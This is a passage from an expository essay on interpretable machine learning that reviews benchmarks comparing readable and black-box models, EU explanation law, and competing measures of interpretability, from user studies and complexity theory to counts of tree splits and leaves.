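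Researchers outside Rudin's group have found similar results for additive models. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with linear models, decision trees and five black boxes (random forests, two forms of boosted trees and two neural networks) on 20 data sets. The additive models were competitive with the black boxes in accuracy and did better on six measures of how readable a model's form is, such as how many terms it has and whether its curves are smooth. Twenty data sets is a small sample, but the comparison included boosted trees, which are among the strongest methods for tabular data.

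*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger benchmark of 300 data sets. Its additive model ranked in the top third of about 30 methods in each kind of task, with results comparable to those of leading boosted trees and neural networks. The ranking does not measure how far the model fell short of the best method. The model is also less readable than its type suggests, because it includes a function for every pair of features. With 20 features, a person would have to study 20 curves and 190 heat maps to see everything it does. A version with only the single-feature curves did worse in the paper's trials, so some of the accuracy came from the pairwise functions, which are the hardest part to read.

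Dimitriadis and colleagues also tested how well models predict cases unlike their training data. For 40 data sets, they removed a region of cases from the training data and tested the models on it. The additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a popular program for boosted trees (p = 0.006). This could matter more than a small difference on a standard benchmark, since a lender's future applicants may differ from past ones. However, the researchers compared the additive model with only one black box and chose the missing regions to be difficult.

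Black boxes for tables have also improved. TabPFN is a neural network pretrained on millions of artificial data sets, so it can make predictions for a new table without further training. In 2025, its developers reported in *Nature* that it beat carefully tuned boosted trees on tables with up to 10,000 rows. A readable model that matches boosted trees may therefore be less accurate than the best black box, at least on small tables, which are common in medicine. Rudin's premise needs to be tested again whenever the best black box changes.

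Developers also have to find the right interpretable model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets, 137 for regression and 79 for yes/no classification. Four methods are counted twice among the 16 because they were tested on both tasks. The methods ranked clearly in regression, led by explainable boosting machines, which are additive models built from many small trees, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. The researchers could also predict fairly reliably from a data set's characteristics which method would do well on it.

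In classification, they found that the methods' results overlapped and the best method depended on the data set. The characteristics that worked for regression gave no useful guidance. Most of the decisions in Rudin's argument, such as whether to grant bail or a loan, are classifications. A developer who tries one readable method and finds it less accurate than a black box has therefore learned little about whether another readable method would match the black box.

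Billa and colleagues found that methods that explicitly enforce sparsity took significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax". The extra time hardly matters to a bank that trains a model once a year, but it is a bigger problem for someone who wants to compare many versions of a model or retrain it every day. The benchmark did not include black boxes, so it does not measure how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model. Billa and colleagues also judged interpretability by the type of method and by size. They counted methods such as k-nearest neighbours as interpretable, although this method predicts from the most similar past cases and can be difficult to follow when each case has many features.

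These results make Rudin's third premise credible for many tabular datasets with meaningful features, especially if additive models count as readable. They support it less strongly for very short lists and small trees. The Florida list matched every competitor, but no method did well on that data.

### Images, text and remaining gaps

The premise is weakest for images and text. A pixel or a single word often means little without its surroundings, so a model has to build its own features before it can predict well, and people find those features hard to interpret. Rudin recognises that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there. She proposes designs such as ProtoPNet, which is accurate but still has opaque early layers, so it supports the premise only if a partly interpretable model is good enough.

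The gap is easier to see in language models. Madsen and colleagues' Steerling-8B trails similar-sized models that had more training, even though most of it is just as opaque as they are. Nobody has built a fully readable model of comparable ability, so for tasks such as summarising medical records, the practical choice is between a partly readable model, a black box with post-hoc explanations and no model at all.

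Post-hoc explanations can help developers find faults in a model even if they are not completely faithful. In one study, a network that looked for pneumonia in X-rays had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which described the equipment, not the patient's lungs. Rudin says that an interpretable model would have revealed this, but a post-hoc explanation would have done so too. A developer can find such a fault from a clue that leads to further tests, but a patient who wants to know the reason for a diagnosis needs a more faithful explanation.

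The argument no longer settles which model to use if the best readable model is somewhat less accurate than the best black box. Suppose the readable model classifies 84% of loan applicants correctly and the black box 85%. The readable model then makes 100 more mistakes per 10,000 applicants. It could still be the better choice if loan officers who read it catch more than 100 mistakes they would otherwise miss, or if it is more accurate on new kinds of applicants. Whether people do better with readable models is a separate empirical question.

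In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz argue that such choices depend less on moral values than many philosophers think. They say a real trade-off exists only if no available model is both accurate and interpretable, and neither option is clearly better overall. Once developers specify where and for what purpose they will use a model, they may find one that is both, or see that one option serves the purpose better. The lender, for example, would measure how often officers catch mistakes before deciding whether one percentage point matters. But the 100 extra mistakes may fall on different people from those whom the readable model helps, and the lender can't determine by measurement whether that is fair.

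### What European law asks for

Rudin suggests two rules for governments. The stricter one would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task, so that others could judge whether the black box is worth it. The weaker rule seems easier to defend, since it would produce the evidence needed to support the third premise. Companies would also have less reason to object to it, although some would have to reveal that a free, simple model does as well as the product they sell.

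European Union law contains neither rule. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, and gives those people a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained this right in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose automated credit assessment had led a mobile phone company to refuse someone a contract for 10 euros a month. The court held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Giving them a complex formula is not enough, but telling them how far different data would have changed the result may be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which decides how much to disclose. The words "actually applied" count against unfaithful explanations,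 and so favour readable models to some extent. But a lender could also follow the court's suggestion by running a black box again with different data, and a lender with a readable model would still have to explain it in terms the applicant can understand. The EU's AI Act also provides for clear and meaningful explanations of the part that certain high-risk systems play in decisions, without requiring the systems to be intrinsically interpretable.

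## Why there is no standard measure of interpretability

Under either rule Rudin proposed, a regulator would have to decide which models count as interpretable. Interpretability has no test equivalent to the one for accuracy, where anyone can run two models on the same new cases and count the mistakes. In *Dynamic Model Tree for Interpretable Data Stream Learning*, Haug, Broelemann and Kasneci (2022) write that interpretability "cannot be measured in a standardized way", which is why researchers use measures of size instead. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) still calls it an open question which formal conditions make a model interpretable.

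### The reader and the task

How easy a model is to understand depends on who is reading it and why. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) propose several factors that may matter as hypotheses to test, including the reader's available time and expertise. Someone making a decision at a patient's bedside has to understand an explanation quickly, while a scientist may be willing to study it for hours. Experts can group many details into a few familiar units, and may even prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one. A measure that favors smaller models would rank those two in the wrong order for these experts.

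*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) defines interpretability relative to a user, represented as a function that takes a translated version of the model's input and reasons from it. A model is completely interpretable for that user if the user's reasoning matches the model's for every possible input, and otherwise it may be interpretable to some degree. The share of inputs on which the two agree could serve as a measure, but it would depend on the user as well as the model. Checking every input is also intractable, since 30 yes/no features allow more than a billion combinations. A researcher could check a sample, but that requires an experiment with people, which most people who use model size as a measure hope to avoid.

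### Outcomes that need not move together

Even for one group of readers, no single quantity measures interpretability. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) treat it as a latent property, which people can neither set nor observe directly. Developers can change factors that may influence it, such as the number of features, the design of the screen, or whether users see the model's workings. Researchers can measure its possible effects, such as how well people predict the model's output, how closely they follow its advice, and whether they notice its mistakes.

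These outcomes don't always rise and fall together, so researchers can't just measure the one that is easiest to measure and ignore the rest. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments with apartment prices, showing people a model's workings could help them predict its output but make them worse at correcting a large mistake. Which outcome matters depends on the user. A regulator may want to know why a lender refused one person, while a data scientist wants to find faults and a manager wants to make better decisions.

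*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, accordingly lists several human measures side by side. One is how much an explanation raises the chance that a person predicts the model's behaviour correctly:

utility = P(correct prediction with explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

A second measure has the same form, but uses the chance that a person fixes an error in the model. A third is how much people agree on what an explanation means. These measures can also give conflicting results. If everyone misreads an explanation in the same way, they agree perfectly, but their predictions may be worse than they would have been without the explanation. Combining the three measures into one score would require deciding how much weight to give each, which depends on what the explanation is for.

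### One lending rule in several forms

Counts avoid these problems because they don't depend on the reader, but they have another problem. Suppose the lender now records five warning signs and rejects anyone with at least three. As a scoring system, this rule needs five weights of 1 and a threshold of 3.

A decision tree has to test one sign at a time and branch on each result. A path can end as soon as three signs are found to be present, or three absent. The tree has 20 leaves: two after three tests, six after four and twelve after five. A tree with two branches at every split has one fewer split than leaves, so this one has 19 splits, and its depth is 5. Testing the signs in a different order doesn't make the tree smaller, because the signs are interchangeable.

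The rule can take other forms as well:

| Form | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Scoring system | 5 weights of 1 and a threshold of 3 |
| Decision tree | 19 splits, 20 leaves, depth 5 |
| Diagram in which branches can merge | 9 splits, 2 leaves, depth 5 |
| List of if-then rules | 10 rules with 3 conditions each, and a default |

The diagram is smaller than the tree because branches with the same number of present and absent signs can share their remaining tests. All four forms give every applicant the same decision, so any difference in interpretability must come from the form. But the counts do not measure how large that difference is. The tree looks about as simple as the scoring system when measured by depth, since each involves at most five signs, but almost four times as complicated when measured by the number of splits.

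Each view suits a different reader. A loan officer with one applicant can follow the tree in three to five steps, which is no more work than counting signs. A regulator who wants to know the whole policy can read it off the scoring system at once, but would have to compare the tree's 20 leaves to discover that it only checks for at least three signs. The difference in size widens quickly as the rule grows. With 21 signs and a threshold of 11, the scoring system has 21 weights and the tree has 705,431 splits.

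Linear models are not always more compact than trees. Suppose the lender rejects employees only for missed payments and self-employed applicants only for high debts. A tree can express this rule with three splits, but no linear model over the same three features can express it. Consider two applicants the lender rejects, an employee with a missed payment and a self-employed person with high debts, and two it accepts, an employee with high debts and a self-employed person with a missed payment. Each pair contains one employee, one missed payment and one case of high debts, so any linear model gives both pairs the same total score. But the rejected pair would need a higher total, because both rejected applicants must reach the threshold for rejection and both accepted applicants must fall below it.

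There is no fixed way to convert the number of splits in a decision tree into an equivalent number of weights in a linear model. In their benchmark of interpretable methods, Billa and colleagues count non-zero coefficients for linear models and nodes for trees, and compare sizes only within each family. Other units are just as hard to convert. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how anyone could compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes, since a prototype can contain much more information than a feature.

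Some models mix units of size, such as splits and weights. Haug and colleagues work with model trees, which have a small linear model at each leaf instead of a fixed prediction. Such a tree can express the three-of-five rule as a single leaf. Counting only its splits would give a size of zero, although the reader still has to add up five weights.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the ways of evaluating interpretability into three levels, by how close each is to the actual use of a model, instead of proposing a single measure.

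Application-grounded evaluation tests real users on the real task. To find out whether a model helps loan officers catch bad decisions, a researcher would have officers review applications with its help and count the bad decisions they caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the result with how well people do when another person has written the explanation. This kind of test gives the strongest evidence, but specialists' time is expensive.

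Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task, so researchers can recruit participants without special training. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output for a given input, or work out what would have to change for the output to be different. Researchers can control the difficulty, for example by limiting the time, but they have to assume that the simple task captures what matters in the real one.

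Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes a proxy for interpretability, such as the number of splits, and tries to improve it. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once someone has validated the type of model or the proxy, for example through human-grounded experiments. They also allow it for methods at an early stage and where experiments with people would be unethical. Without validation, showing that a new algorithm produces trees with fewer leaves does not show that the trees are more interpretable.

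This condition is hard to meet because an experiment validates a proxy only for particular readers and a particular task. The choice of proxy can also depend on the data. Lage and colleagues built a method that uses studies with people to choose among accurate models. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) report in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* that the proxy this method ended up optimising for decision trees differed between data sets, so that it might be the number of nodes on some and the mean path length on others.

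To find out which proxies suit which uses, Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a large table with real tasks as rows and methods as columns. One cell might show how well a decision tree of depth less than 4 helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30. Researchers could then look for patterns that predict which methods would work for a new task. They expected the table to be expensive to fill because every cell requires an experiment in a real application.

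### Decision complexity

Several researchers have tried to find a common scale that needs no such table. In *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023) proposed decision complexity, the minimum number of parameters a trained classifier needs to make a prediction for a new case. They proposed it to compare their shallow trees with much more complex models, which were on average 4.2 percentage points more accurate.

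For a tree, they count all the nodes, and for a forest, the nodes of all its trees. A linear model gets one point per feature, plus possibly one for the constant, and a neural network gets one per connection. A k-nearest-neighbours model gets one per training case, because it compares each new case with all of them. Jo and colleagues calculated the scores on three data sets, which concern reoffending (the COMPAS data), income and credit:

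| Model | Reoffending | Income | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Full tree of depth 3 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| CART tree with no depth limit | 779 | 5,101 | 329 |
| Neural network with 100 hidden units | 700 | 1,300 | 2,100 |
| Random forest of 100 trees | 59,126 | 273,861 | 17,956 |

The scale seems right to rank small trees and logistic regression as the simplest models and the forest as the most complex, but its ranking of the models in between is less convincing. On two of the three data sets, the neural network scores as simpler than the ordinary CART tree, although Jo and colleagues rated the tree's simulatability as medium and the network's as low. The scale counts a node and a connection equally, even though a node tests a named feature while many of a network's connections carry the output of an unnamed unit.

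The count for trees also fits the definition poorly. In the three-of-five tree, an applicant passes at most five splits and one leaf, but the tree's decision complexity is 39 because every node counts. A nearest-neighbour model that stored the correct decision for each of the 32 possible applicants would score 32, so it would count as simpler than the tree even though it is a list of cases that doesn't contain the rule.

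Decision complexity also does not account for how easily a reader can understand each parameter. A weight of 1 counts as much as a weight of 53.2, and a feature named "missed payment" counts as much as one labeled with an anonymous code.

### Counting the reader's operations

Slack and colleagues count the operations a model performs on a particular input, to estimate how much work a person would have to do to run it by hand. In a tree, each split requires three operations: looking up a value, checking whether the node is a leaf, and choosing a branch. The leaf adds two more. In their example, an input that reached a leaf after 5 splits took 17 operations, and one that reached a leaf after 10 splits took 32. By the same rules, the three-of-five tree takes between 11 and 17 operations, depending on the applicant. Unlike decision complexity, this measure does not count branches that the applicant's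 input never reaches.

The researchers then tested the proxy with people, as Doshi-Velez and Kim had called for. They recruited 1,000 participants online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple arithmetic check and said they had really tried. Each participant received a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with three hidden units, all trained on artificial data with two to five unnamed features. For each model, participants worked out the yes/no output for one input, then judged what the output would be after a small change to that input.

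On the first task, 77% of people were right with the tree, 64% with the logistic regression and 60% with the network, where guessing would give 50%. On the second, the results were 77%, 62% and 54%, and the network's result was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. With more operations, people took longer, but their accuracy clearly fell only for trees.

If operation counts are a common scale, people should find two models of different types about equally hard when their counts are equal. The study could not test this for logistic regression and neural networks because the networks always needed more operations. People may have found the networks harder because of the extra operations or because of the type of model.

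People also spent much less time on the second task than on the first. Slack and colleagues take this as a sign that people reasoned from their earlier answer instead of running the model again. If so, the operation count describes a calculation that they mostly skipped. It doesn't account for shortcuts or for the reader's knowledge of what the features mean. For example, a program that runs the three-of-five scoring system multiplies five values by 1 and adds up the products, while a person just counts the signs.

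### A language model as the reader

A more recent proposal, *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026), replaces the human reader with a language model. The researchers wanted an automatic score that worked for every type of model, unlike tree depth or the number of coefficients. They fit a model to artificial data, print it as text, and ask a language model questions about the fitted model's behavior, which it must answer from the text alone. The questions include which feature matters most, what the model predicts for a given input, and which input would produce a given output. The score is the share of questions that the language model answers correctly. The researchers kept 157 of the 200 tests for the final comparison.

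This score puts different types of model on one scale. Ordinary linear regression scored 0.69 and a decision tree with at most eight leaves scored 0.66, while TabPFN, the pretrained neural network for tabular data, scored 0.17. The researchers then had AI coding agents invent models that did well on both this score and accuracy. One scored 0.71 and predicted almost as well as TabPFN.

The score depends on the printed text as well as on the model. If two programs computed the same function, the one that printed a clearer summary would pass more tests. To discourage cheating, Singh and colleagues told the agents not to write the answers into the text, and held-out tests provide a further check. The score also depends on the language model that reads the text, which was GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A stronger model might pass more tests with the same text.

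Singh and colleagues designed the score for AI agents that analyse data, and such agents performed better on a data-analysis benchmark when they had the new models. This helps validate the score for its intended readers, but it does not show that a loan officer would find the same models easy to understand, since a person and a language model may struggle with different things. Adding up 20 products, for example, may be tedious for a person but routine for a language model.

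### The difficulty of explaining a decision

Computational complexity theory offers a measure that doesn't depend on a human reader. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) ask how long a computer would need, in the worst case, to answer questions about a model's decisions. They call one class of models more "c-interpretable" than another for a given question if that question provably falls in an easier complexity class for the first.

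They study three main questions, or queries, about models with yes/no features. Suppose the lender uses the three-of-five rule to reject an applicant who has four of the five warning signs.

- The smallest change is the smallest number of features that would have to change to alter the decision. Here it is two, because the lender accepts anyone with two signs.
- A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that fixes the decision whatever the other features are. The applicant's four signs together form one, and so do any three of them. The query asks for the smallest, which here contains three signs.
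- The count of completions applies when only some features are known. If two signs are present and the other three are unknown, there are eight possible combinations, and seven of them lead to rejection.

Anyone can work these out on paper for five signs. The theory describes how the work grows as models get larger. A problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which usually means a computer can handle large cases. Nobody knows such a method for NP-complete problems, although a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still, because even checking a solution can be hard. The class #P contains counting problems, and nobody knows a practical method for large cases of the hardest ones either.

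| Query | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count of completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The separations assume that P ≠ NP and similar conjectures, which most experts believe but nobody has proved. Under these assumptions, all three queries are harder to answer for neural networks than for trees, and two of them are harder for neural networks than for linear models. This agrees with the common opinion that neural networks are the least interpretable of the three model types.

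The table gives no overall ranking of trees and linear models, because each is easier to analyse for a different task. In a linear model, each feature pushes the score towards or away from the threshold by a fixed amount. A program can therefore sort the features by how strongly they support the decision and take them from the top until it has the smallest change or the smallest sufficient reason. A tree has no such fixed order, and the path to a decision may include unnecessary tests, so it need not be the shortest reason. Counting is easier with a tree, because a program can work from the leaves upwards and add up the completions below each node. With a linear model, it has to count the combinations of weights that reach the threshold, which resembles counting the ways to pack a bag without exceeding a weight limit.

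Barceló and colleagues show that this last difficulty disappears for linear models if the weights are small whole numbers, as they are in a scoring system. They also show that a program can quickly approximate the count well for any linear model, but not for neural networks. Linear models and neural networks are therefore less evenly matched than they look in the table.

A finer version of the theory allows comparisons between networks of different depths. Under a further unproved assumption, finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, if the weights do not have too many digits. This supports the belief that deeper networks are less interpretable, but only for one query and only when the depths are very different.

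Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern the worst case and single decisions, and that the ranking depends on which queries one picks. They do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, found further examples of this dependence among models whose workings are fully visible. Some explanations are harder to compute for decision sets, which are unordered collections of if-then rules, than for decision trees, even though the rules look simpler. They conclude that each type of model makes some explanations easy to compute and others very hard, so models are not just interpretable or uninterpretable.

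The results also depend on which inputs count. A sufficient reason has to hold whatever the other features are, including combinations that never occur, such as a 19-year-old applicant who has had the same job for 20 years. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, examined what happens when explanations have to ignore unrealistic inputs. This requires a second model that recognises realistic inputs, and it may be much more complex than the first. In their example, a simple tree tells images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1. If images of cats and other digits also count as inputs, a program can find in polynomial time a sufficient reason from which no pixel can be dropped. If a neural network is used to exclude those images, the problem becomes NP-hard, which changes the tree's place in the ranking even though the tree is the same.

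The theory is also limited because it measures time relative to the size of the model. The tree for 21 warning signs counts as easy to query because the work grows moderately with the number of nodes, even though it has more than 700,000 splits. No person could search all of them, though a computer can in moments. The measure would also stay the same if someone replaced every feature name with an anonymous code.

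### Why ensembles are hard to explain

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to models that vote. On the three queries in the table, ensembles of trees or of linear models fall into the same complexity classes as neural networks. The difficulty comes from combining the votes, because it remains even if every member is tiny. Similarly, the loan officer can read any tree in a forest without learning how the forest will vote.

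Reducing the number of models in an ensemble has different effects on trees and linear models. With only two linear models, finding the smallest change is already hard, and with five, finding the smallest sufficient reason is in the same complexity class as it is for neural networks. The proof for two models uses a problem about adding up numbers that is hard only when the numbers can have many digits, so it has little bearing on two scoring systems with small whole-number points.

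For trees, a small fixed number keeps most queries manageable, including the calculation of SHAP values under the assumption that features are independent. The smallest sufficient reason is an exception, since it is already hard for a single tree. For the other queries, the number of steps grows roughly as

mᵏ

where m is the largest number of leaves in any tree and k is the number of trees. Bassan and colleagues therefore advise developers who care about explanations to use a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones.

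They call this property computational interpretability and distinguish it from human understanding. A model can rank higher than another on one and lower on the other. Three trees with 1,000 leaves each give a billion combinations of leaves, which a computer can search. A hundred trees with four leaves each give more than 10⁶⁰, which it can't. A loan officer could read any of the four-leaf trees at a glance but would probably give up on a tree with 1,000 leaves.

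## Counting splits, nodes and leaves

Researchers who compare decision trees usually count the parts of the tree, rather than using complexity classes or a language model's answers. For example, *Learning Sparse Decision Trees via Transformer Variational Auto-Encoders* (2026) plots the predictive score of several tree learners against the average number of leaves in their trees, to find the learners that no other learner beats on both measures.

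Tree size is usually measured by counting splits, leaves or nodes, where nodes include both splits and leaves. The smallest tree is a single leaf with no splits. If every split has two branches, replacing a leaf with a split and two new leaves increases the number of splits and the number of leaves by one each. A tree with s splits therefore has s + 1 leaves and 2s + 1 nodes, so all three counts rank such trees in the same order.

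The rule fails if splits can have more than two branches. Quinlan's tree for Saturday mornings has 3 splits, like the lending tree, but 5 leaves instead of 4, because outlook has three possible values. A tree that divides age into nine ranges can have one split and nine leaves. Reporting only the number of splits makes such trees look smaller than they are.

### The price of a leaf

Leaf counts also help determine which tree a program learns. CART's pruning formula adds a penalty α for each leaf to the tree's error. For example, cutting a tree from 6 leaves to 3 might raise its error from 0.10 to 0.13, but it would lower the total penalty by 3α.

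| Price per leaf | Total for 6 leaves | Total for 3 leaves | Better tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 6 leaves |
| 0.005 | 0.13 | 0.145 | 6 leaves |
| 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.16 | Tie |
| 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 3 leaves |

The three extra leaves lower the error by 0.03, or 0.01 each, so they are worth keeping only if a leaf costs less than 0.01. In general, cutting off a branch pays if

(increase in error) / (number of leaves saved) < α

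CART calculates this ratio for every branch, cuts the branch with the lowest ratio, and repeats until only the root remains. This produces a series of smaller and smaller trees, each of which is the best pruned tree for some range of penalties per leaf.

Developers usually choose the penalty for each leaf by testing which value gives the best predictions on held-out data. According to van der Linden and colleagues, the program RPart picks the highest penalty whose error is within one standard error of the lowest. They picked the penalty with the lowest error instead, and got larger trees that predicted better. A lender who wants loan officers to read the tree could set a higher penalty than the one that predicts best. At a penalty of 0.01, the lender would accept up to one more mistake per 100 applicants for each leaf removed.

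A penalty on each leaf can rule out trees that a limit on size would allow. Some researchers have set the penalty to 1/n to get trees with at most n leaves, which van der Linden and colleagues consider too strict. With a penalty of 0.1, a tree with 10 leaves and no errors has a total of 1. A single leaf that always predicts the more common of two classes has an error of at most 0.5 and a total of at most 0.6, so minimizing the total would rule out the perfect tree.

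### Optimal sparse trees

Pruning can only cut back the tree that the learner has grown, so a poor first split remains unless pruning removes the whole tree.

The lender in the earlier example rejects employees only for missed payments and self-employed applicants only for high debts. Suppose half of all applicants are employees, half have missed a payment, half have high debts, and these facts are independent. The lender then rejects half of the employees and half of the self-employed, so testing for employment first gives no information about the decision. Testing first for a missed payment gives 0.189 bits, as does testing for high debts. A greedy learner therefore starts with one of those two tests and needs 5 splits and 6 leaves to represent the policy. A tree that starts with employment needs only 3 splits and 4 leaves. Pruning cannot turn the larger tree into the smaller one, because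 every cut would introduce mistakes.

An optimal sparse tree avoids this problem. It is the tree with the lowest sum of error and leaf penalty among all possible trees, usually up to some maximum depth, as in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025). Finding the best tree of a limited size is NP-hard. A tree of depth 4 has up to 15 splits, and with 100 yes/no features, there are 100¹⁵, or 10³⁰, ways to choose the features for those splits.

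Programs don't have to try them all, because once the test at the root is fixed, the best tree for the left branch does not depend on the right branch. A program can therefore solve the two sides separately, which reduces the work in the example to about 800 million candidate splits. Programs save more time by storing results for groups of cases that come up again, and by abandoning choices that cannot beat the best tree found so far. For the last two levels, they can count how often each pair of features occurs together in each class, and use those counts to calculate the errors of all trees of depth two.

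The amount of computation still grows exponentially with depth. Van der Linden and colleagues found that their program could handle trees of depth 4 on data with up to about 250 yes/no features and 100,000 cases. Numerical features first have to be converted into yes/no questions, such as whether income is above some threshold, and the researchers allowed ten thresholds per feature.

Optimal trees can be much smaller than greedy ones without being less accurate. When van der Linden and colleagues generated data from random trees of depth 3, both CART and the optimal method predicted new cases perfectly once they had enough data. CART used 11 leaves and the optimal method used 8, as many as the true tree. With 10,000 training cases of electricity price data, the two methods were about equally accurate, but the optimal tree had 8 leaves and CART's had more than 100.

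The electricity result is atypical. Across 180 data sets, optimal trees were on average 1.3 percentage points more accurate than CART's when both had a maximum depth of 3, and 1.0 points more accurate at a maximum depth of 4. On data sets with at most 250 cases, the advantage at depth 4 was only 0.2 points, which is within the margin of error. Without a depth limit, CART's trees were much larger than the optimal trees of depth 4 and slightly, but not significantly, more accurate.

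An "optimal" tree can also be large, depending on what the program optimises. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) compared CART with DL8.5, which looks for the most accurate tree within a depth limit. On data about blood donors, CART's trees had 166 nodes on average and DL8.5's had 24. On data about rice grains, CART's trees had 3 nodes (a single split) and DL8.5's had 30. A program that doesn't penalise extra leaves will keep any that reduce the training error even slightly.

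### The Dynamic Model Tree

Haug and colleagues counted splits to show that their trees were simpler than others, although they wrote that there is no standardised way to measure interpretability. Their trees learn from data streams, such as credit card transactions, which arrive continuously and are too large to store. The patterns in a stream can change over time, which researchers call concept drift.

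The standard tree for this purpose is the Hoeffding tree. It splits a leaf only when a statistical bound indicates that enough cases have reached the leaf to choose a split. The basic version, VFDT, never revises its old splits and can grow indefinitely.

A Dynamic Model Tree instead keeps a small linear model at every node, including the inner ones. It splits a leaf if two new linear models would fit the cases sufficiently better than the existing one. It also replaces a branch if a single linear model or a different split would fit sufficiently better. For a new split, the condition is

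gain ≥ k − ln ε

where the gain is the improvement in log-likelihood, a measure of fit, k is the number of parameters in one linear model, and ε is a tolerance that the developer sets. With 8 parameters and a tolerance of one in ten million, the gain must be at least 24.1. This is another price for a leaf, and it is higher if the leaf's model has more parameters.

So that these trees would not look too simple, Haug and colleagues used a rule that also counts linear leaves:

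- Each inner node counts as one split.
- A leaf with a fixed prediction adds nothing.
- A leaf with a linear model adds one split if there are two classes, because the model divides the cases once more.
- If there are more than two classes, such a leaf adds one split per class.

A tree with two inner nodes and three linear leaves thus has 5 splits for a yes/no decision and 17 for five classes. The researchers also counted one parameter for each inner node, one for each fixed leaf, and at least one per feature for each linear leaf. The table shows averages over 13 data sets. FIMT-DD is an older model tree, and EFDT and HT-Ada are Hoeffding trees that can revise their splits.

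| Model | F1 score | Splits | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Model Tree | 0.78 | 17.7 | 290 |
| FIMT-DD | 0.74 | 22.2 | 337 |
| EFDT | 0.73 | 27.0 | 55 |
| HT-Ada | 0.69 | 47.6 | 103 |
| VFDT | 0.70 | 188.5 | 378 |

The Dynamic Model Tree has the fewest splits but only the third-fewest parameters. Compared with VFDT, it has 91% fewer splits but only 23% fewer parameters. VFDT's parameter count is its number of nodes, 2 × 188.5 + 1 = 378, while most of the Dynamic Model Tree's parameters are weights in its leaves.

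On the poker hands data set, which has 10 features and 9 classes, the relative size of the Dynamic Model Tree and EFDT depends heavily on the counting rule. The Dynamic Model Tree was counted as having exactly 9 splits throughout. A single linear leaf already counts as 9 splits, so the tree never split and was just one linear model. EFDT had 10.0 splits on average, so the two models look about equally simple by this count. By parameters, the Dynamic Model Tree was almost four times as large, with 80 against 21. Neither count measures whether a person would rather read 80 weights or a tree with about 10 tests.

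Haug and colleagues preferred to count splits, partly because readers can see from the weights in a linear leaf which features matter for that group of cases. They warned that neither count is always a clear sign of interpretability. They had more trust in guarantees about how the tree behaves, such as a guarantee that it keeps a simpler version of itself if that version fits equally well.

The comparison with FIMT-DD is easier to interpret because both models have linear leaves. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, both had an F1 score of 0.88, but the Dynamic Model Tree averaged 2.3 splits and 27 parameters, while FIMT-DD averaged 75.5 splits and 649 parameters. When the models are of the same type and predict equally well, the choice of what to count matters much less.

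Haug and colleagues also argued that a low count at each moment is not enough for a model that changes over time. People must also be able to understand the changes, such as why the model split a certain node at a certain time. A tree that replaced all five of its splits every night would always have five splits, but a loan officer would have to learn it again every morning. Each change to the Dynamic Model Tree's structure can be explained, because the tree changes its structure only when the fit improves by a calculated amount, which may reflect a change in the data. The researchers did not test whether people find such explanations helpful, and they left a formal definition of interpretability over time to later work.

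### What one split can contain

Counting splits treats them all as equally hard to read. The lending tree's split for high debts checks whether debts are above half of yearly income, so it combines two amounts. A tree that had debts and income as separate features could only approximate this split with a series of steps. If it divided incomes into ten bands and used a different debt limit for each, it would need 19 splits and would still misclassify some applicants near the boundary. The tree with the ratio has fewer splits and is also easier to read, because most people understand the ratio.

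But a split could also test whether 0.7 × debts − 0.2 × income + 1.3 × age is below 4, and this would still count as one split. Van der Linden and colleagues excluded trees with such splits from their comparison because people find them harder to understand. *Optimal hypersurface decision trees* (2025) also allows splits along curved surfaces through several features. On synthetic data, these trees were smaller and more accurate than trees with ordinary splits, but their size is a poor measure of how hard they are to read.

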